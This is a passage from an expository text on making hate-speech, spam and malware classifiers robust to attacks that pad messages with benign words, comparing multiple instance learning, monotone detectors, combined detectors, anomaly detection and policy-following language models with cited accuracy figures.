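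Splitting a post into sentences and classifying each one creates more chances for a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, and the errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% of harmless posts with 20 sentences. Splitting can also separate a quotation from the sentence that rejects it, or an insult from the name of its target. HateCheck has 133 cases in which the hate depends on a reference from one sentence to another. Splitting also doesn't remove the effect of benign words inside the hateful sentence itself.

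Multiple instance learning builds the rule into training. Each text is a "bag" of parts, and the bag is positive if at least one part is positive. People label only the bags, so the algorithm has to work out which parts are responsible. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, applied this to spam with a version of logistic regression. If the parts have probabilities p₁ to pₖ of being spam, the email's probability is:

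P(spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

Adding another part cannot lower this number. For the two sentences above, with "hateful" in place of "spam", the toy probabilities of 0.92 and 0.03 give a total of 0.92.

The result depends on how the program divides the text, and the researchers tried four methods. Split-half cuts the email in the middle. Split-term sorts the words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate-looking groups by how often each word occurs in spam and legitimate training emails. Split-projection and split-subtraction each derive two parts by comparing the email with an average spam message and an average legitimate one.

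They divided 36,674 emails into 11 periods, trained on each period and tested on the next. They then added as many as 500 good words to half of the spam messages in the test set. The table gives recall at a fixed precision of 0.9.

| Filter | No added words | 500 words added to half the spam |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple instance, split-term | 0.963 | 0.927 |
| Multiple instance, split-half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
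| Multiple instance, split-projection | 0.938 | 0.607 |
| Multiple instance, split-subtraction | 0.974 | 0.565 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Support vector machine | 0.984 | 0.531 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |

Only half of the spam was padded with added words, so a recall near 0.5 means the filter missed nearly all the padded messages. If recall on the unpadded half stayed the same, logistic regression caught about 15% of the padded messages and split-term caught about 89%.

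Split-half did poorly because 500 good words are enough to fill both halves of many emails. Spreading the good words through the message instead of appending them lowered its recall further, from 0.673 to 0.506. The position of the words does not affect split-term.

Split-term did worse in a harsher test, where the attacker knew the training data and the filter's vocabulary and added every good word to every spam message. Its recall fell to 0.743 and its precision to 0.772. Logistic regression's recall fell to 0.057, but Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes. Split-term probably did worse because the formula protects only against new parts. Split-term puts the added words into an existing part, where they can lower that part's probability.

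When the group discarded the neutral and legitimate-looking words, adding good words had no effect, but the filter's recall never exceeded 0.757, even on email without added words. Benign words had evidently helped the filter recognise legitimate email, and without them it needed a higher threshold for classifying email as spam.

Sorting words this way would also make a hate speech detector wrongly flag messages that quote hate to denounce it, because the words rejecting the quotation would usually land in a different part from the quoted hate.

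### Monotone detectors

Discarding benign words is one way to build a monotone detector, whose score can never fall when someone adds text. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, give the general definition. Write x ≤ x′ if no feature has a larger value in x than in x′. A detector f is monotone if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

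In logistic regression, this means no feature has a negative weight. If the toy classifier's weights for "love" and the unknown token were 0, "I hate you" would score 2.4 no matter what anyone appended. In practice, a developer trains the model under this restriction so that the bias and the remaining weights can adjust. A neural network is monotone if its weights, excluding biases, are never negative and its activation functions never decrease.

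*Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) notes that, with yes-or-no features, training a network with non-negative weights amounts to learning a monotone Boolean function, a rule that combines features with "and" and "or" but never with "not". Such a rule can flag a text that contains "hate" and the name of a group, but it cannot make an exception for texts that also contain a denial.

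Every study that measured the cost found a loss of accuracy when nobody was attacking.

| Task and measure | Ordinary model | Monotone model |
|---|---|---|
| Spam from 2006, accuracy | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Spam from 2007, accuracy | 99.7% | 93.6% |
| Malware (MalConv), accuracy | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Malware (Incer and colleagues), detection rate at about 1% false alarms | 74.6% | 61.9% |

The first three rows come from *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, which also measured the benefit. An attacker who knew the ordinary spam filters' weights could get every spam message through by adding seven words in the 2006 data and four in the 2007 data. No added word could help against the monotone filters. However, the accuracy loss on the 2006 emails is severe. About two thirds of them are spam, so blocking everything would be about 66% accurate.

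Part of the loss that Incer and colleagues report comes from their choice of features. They dropped features that an attacker can change freely in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, and kept features from only 8 of the original 13 categories. Monotone models can still use some benign evidence if attackers cannot fake it. A digital signature from a trusted company lowers a program's score, because malware authors can rarely obtain one. The nearest equivalent in moderation might be an account's history. Gröndahl and colleagues suggest methods based on users' behaviour could be a useful alternative to classifying text.

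A guarantee about added features can fail if adding text also removes features. The monotone version of MalConv still missed 0.6% of the padded files because it takes inputs of a fixed length, and the appended bytes had replaced filler that slightly raised its score. Word n-grams cause a similar problem, since inserting "love" into "hate you" removes that word pair. Adding a word can also lower the score of a model that uses each word's share of the text, because it reduces the shares of the other words.

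### What monotone detectors cannot do

The guarantee that protects a monotone detector against padding also makes it flag counter-speech that quotes a message it flags. Suppose it flags "I hate you" based on single words. "It was cruel of him to say 'I hate you'" contains the same words and more, so its score is at least as high and it gets flagged too. If such a detector caught every hateful statement that HateCheck's denouncements quote in full, it would misclassify all of those denouncements, regardless of how much training data it had.

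This difficulty is smaller in malware detection. Adding harmless code to a malicious program does not turn the malicious part into a quotation, so the assumption that benign additions change nothing fits programs much better than it fits language.

A monotone word-based model also gains nothing against joined words. Changing "I hate you" to "Ihateyou" removes all three words rather than just adding to them. With a weight of 0 for the unknown token, the toy model's score is just the bias of −1.0, and the message passes. Incer and colleagues would exclude any feature that an attacker can remove so easily, which for a word-based hate speech detector would mean every word.

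A character-based model might resist, by construction, an attack that both joins words and appends "love". Deleting all spaces, in training and in use, protects it against joined words. If it also counts character n-grams and gives none a negative weight, appending "love" cannot lower the score. Gröndahl and colleagues tested training without spaces but not with non-negative weights, so the loss of accuracy is unknown. Misspellings would still get past the model, and it would still flag counter-speech.

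### Running two detectors together

A monotone detector can be used alongside an ordinary one. Incer and colleagues also tested a system that flags a program if either model does. The monotone model caught 56% of the malware and the ordinary one caught 69%. Together they caught 73%, with a false alarm rate of about 1%, while an ordinary model alone caught 74% at a similar rate. Without an attack, the combination therefore detected almost as much malware as an ordinary model alone, and the 56% caught by the monotone model would remain detectable whatever an attacker added.

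Microsoft has used this arrangement in its antivirus service since late 2018. Its monotone models catch less malware overall than its ordinary ones, but they catch some files that the ordinary ones miss because of added benign features. The company reported that, on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one monotone model blocked malware that no other model blocked. This shows that the design can work at scale for malware, but it doesn't show that it would work for moderation.

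In moderation, the false alarms would be harder to accept. If either detector can flag a post, every post denouncing hate that the monotone detector flags stays flagged. A site could instead use a second model to check whether each flagged post is a quotation or a denial. But the guarantee would then be lost, because the final decision would depend on the second model, and added words might cause it to clear a hateful post.

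Posts that grow over time have the same problem. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes scoring a program's activity log as it runs, so that each new line can only raise the probability of malware. This makes sense for a running program, but in a conversation it would prevent a later explanation from lowering the score of an earlier remark.

### Anomaly detection

Gröndahl and colleagues also suggested treating hate speech as an anomaly, an unusual variant of ordinary speech, but they did not build or test a detector based on this idea. Such a detector would typically learn only from ordinary texts and flag any text that differs too much from them. A common measure of difference is surprise, −log₂ P(word), averaged over the words of a text. For example, a word with a probability of 1 in 4,096 has a surprise of 12 bits.

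Average surprise still depends on how much of the text is unusual, rather than whether any part is. If the three words of a hateful message have an average surprise of 12 bits, and someone adds nine common words with 6 bits each, the average falls to (36 + 54) / 12 = 7.5 bits. The detector would again need to take the maximum over parts of the text. A model that considers word order might do better against random additions, since 30 unrelated words in a row are unusual, but not against an added paragraph of ordinary text.

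Anomaly detection is more promising for joined words, because "ihateyou" is a rare string and would stand out. But the detector would also flag "iloveyou", technical terms, foreign words and dialect. It would miss much hateful language, because phrases like "I hate you" consist of common words in a common order.

### Written policies

According to *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), platforms are now turning to large language models that apply a written policy. The policy can say to flag a post if any part of it attacks a group, however much harmless text surrounds it, unless the writer is quoting the attack in order to reject it. A list of keywords or non-negative weights can't express that exception. But a language model won't necessarily follow the policy, so the operator gives up the monotone detector's guarantee.

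Reclaimed slurs show how difficult such exceptions are to apply. The same word can express pride or contempt, and only the surrounding text and the speaker's identity show which. *Policy Over Purpose* tested four general-purpose language models and four systems built for moderation on posts labelled by members of the affected communities. None agreed reliably with those labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Being built for moderation made little difference. The paper argues that a clear policy makes such failures easier to correct, but that correcting them also requires judgement of context, which definitions alone cannot supply.
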